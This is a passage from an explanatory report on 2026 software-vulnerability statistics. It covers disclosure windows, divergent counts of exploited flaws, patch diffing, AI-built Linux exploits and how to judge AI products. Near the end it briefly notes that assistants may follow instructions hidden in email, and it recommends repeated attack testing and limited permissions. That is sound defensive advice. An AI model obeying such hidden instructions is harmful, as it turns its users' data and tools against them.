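A change in disclosure windows could also move attacks between the zero-day and n-day categories. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March, and attackers who found it independently start using it on 20 April. If the patch comes out on 30 May, at the end of a 90-day window, the attack is a zero-day. If a 30-day window gets the patch out on 31 March, the same attack is an n-day. Users who installed the patch are better off, but the number of attacked flaws is the same. After January 2027, fewer zero-days and more n-days might reflect earlier patches as much as a change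 in attackers' methods.

Google also found that half of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes the difference mostly to researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems, so the result is weak evidence that AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws in the same code.

Severity ratings again depend on the scale. Google, which uses its own risk ratings instead of CVSS scores, rated 58% of AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium. Of the findings that outside firms also assessed, Claude rated 77% critical or high. Google and Claude rated different flaws, but a gap this large must come partly from the scales.

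The increase in exploitation is concentrated in the most serious flaws. Attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rated high-risk in all of 2025, and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. The rate for other exploited flaws stayed at 8.25 a month (99 in twelve months, then 66 in eight). Google rates a flaw high-risk if attackers can exploit it reliably, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacle, according to Kelli Vanderlee of Google in Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. If analysts raise some ratings after they see an attack, that explains part of the difference between the two groups.

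### How many flaws attackers use

The number of exploited flaws depends heavily on who counts them.

| Organisation | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 |
| Flashpoint | January–June | 239 |
| CISA, as counted by Flashpoint | January–June | 82 |
| Google | January–August | 141 |
| Rapid7 | April–June | about 40 |
| CISA, as counted by KBY Technologies | 1 January–27 November | 324 |

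VulnCheck's total is high partly because it includes old flaws and accepts evidence from many sources. Of its 495 flaws, 163 (about a third) were in website content management systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Many of these were in WordPress plug-ins. A company that doesn't use these systems has fewer flaws to worry about.

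Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives both of the smaller half-year totals. Its count of 82 flaws for CISA is hard to reconcile with the 324 in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). If both are right, CISA added 242 flaws in the five months after June, about four times as many a month as before. Either CISA began adding flaws much faster or Flashpoint counted only some of the additions. KBY Technologies gives a figure of 224 for 2025, probably for the same part of the year, so by its count additions rose 45%.

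Estimates of how soon exploitation starts differ for similar reasons. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). VulnCheck found evidence of attacks within a month for only 39% of its flaws. Rapid7 probably concentrates on newly disclosed flaws, since it described its 40 flaws for the second quarter as "newly exploited". Its figure is useful for deciding how quickly to install this week's updates, but it doesn't show that a flaw is safe after the first week.

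A narrow list can miss flaws that attackers are already using, as a case from November shows. OpenEMR is an open-source medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck, acting as a CNA, published many OpenEMR flaws in two batches on 8 and 13 November, and the month's total for OpenEMR passed 100. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attacks on VulnCheck's canaries began on 9 November and eventually involved eight flaws, two of them published earlier in the year. As of 4 December, CISA's catalogue included none of the eight.

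The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and the canaries were VulnCheck's own test machines, so the case doesn't show how many clinics attackers reached. But a clinic that relied only on CISA's catalogue would have had no warning. The case is also a reason to be careful about publishing dozens of flaws at once, because a small clinic then has a lot to fix, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

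### Attackers read patches too

Someone can learn what a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the update. The changed lines show where the flaw was, and a new check shows what the old version failed to test. For example, the repaired image library might reject any image that needs more memory than the program has set aside, so an attacker can infer that the old version mishandles such images. Until recently, a specialist needed days or weeks to turn such a clue into a working attack.

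An OpenAI AI system reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). That is about $1,270 per exploit. The exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has limited access to it, so they aren't enough to break in from outside. The price is still low for a criminal group with a valuable target.

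Being able to build an exploit doesn't mean anyone will use it. Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for 19% of the flaws it collected in the first half of 2026, but its count of exploited flaws equaled only about 1% of that collection. Attackers seem to choose flaws mainly for the access they provide. An AI research agent found one attractive flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Markovic reports that one group used it within four days of publication and five more groups did within a week.

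A finder deciding how long to withhold details after a patch needs to consider how much the secrecy delays an attacker. If an attacker needs four days to build an exploit from the patch alone and three days with a full explanation, withholding the explanation for 30 days gives users one extra day. If the attacker needs 25 days without the explanation, users gain 22 days. The delay depends largely on how easy the patch is to read.

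Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to check whether an attacker got in before they installed the fix, because they need some of the same details. The finder can help by publishing the affected versions, temporary protections and signs of an attack on the day of the patch, when they are most useful. A working exploit can wait, because most users don't need it. Signs of an attack will reveal something about the flaw, but much of that will already be clear from the patch.

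None of this helps users who can't update quickly. CISA's three-day limit for the Drupal flaw would have been just fast enough for BeyondTrust and too slow for OpenEMR. When publication is likely to start a race between attackers and defenders, a finder can do more good by warning the companies that protect many users, or by agreeing on a release day when administrators are at work, than by withholding the explanation for another month.

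### Choosing a measure

A team deciding what to patch should start with flaws already known to have been attacked, and check a broader list as well as CISA's. But 23% of the flaws in VulnCheck's half-year data had evidence of an attack by the day they were published, so waiting for a flaw to be listed can mean acting too late. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) recommends also considering how likely an attack is, whether the system is exposed and how much damage an attack could do. CISA's current directive for federal agencies uses similar criteria.

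The number of bugs an update fixes is a poor guide to risk. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that some updates now fix up to 1,000 bugs, and that some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. For a company, one flaw that attackers are exploiting in its public website matters more than hundreds in a feature it has switched off.

Public vulnerability counts are least useful for judging an AI product. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for building agents and 212 in software that runs models. Mascellino reports that only a handful had confirmed attacks, while VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of the year. A company that uses one of these frameworks should check records of both disclosed and exploited flaws. But these are mostly ordinary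 software flaws, so a clean record doesn't mean an assistant will ignore instructions hidden in an email.

A business considering such an assistant would learn more by repeatedly attacking a test copy with the tools and permissions the business plans to use. Even if 200 attempts all fail, the true success rate for that attack could still be as high as about 1.8%. Limiting what the assistant can read and send is therefore a safer basis for the decision than the test alone.

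| Question | Best measure | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must I patch now? | Lists of exploited flaws, matched to the systems the organisation exposes | From hours to years, until someone notices and reports an attack | Attacks that nobody has detected, and flaws missing from a narrow list |
| Is discovery speeding up? | Distinct, confirmed flaws by month of report | One to three months if counts appear only after the window closes | Finders who publish nothing, and companies that fix their own flaws silently |
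| Is this vendor responsive? | Share of valid reports fixed within 90 days, counting only reports at least 90 days old | At least 90 days | Reports the vendor wrongly rejected, and fixes that users haven't installed |
| Is this AI product safe to deploy? | Success rate of attacks on the product with its planned data and permissions, plus its advisories and incident history | As long as the test takes, with a new test after each major change | New attacks, and past flaws that the company fixed on its own servers without telling anyone |
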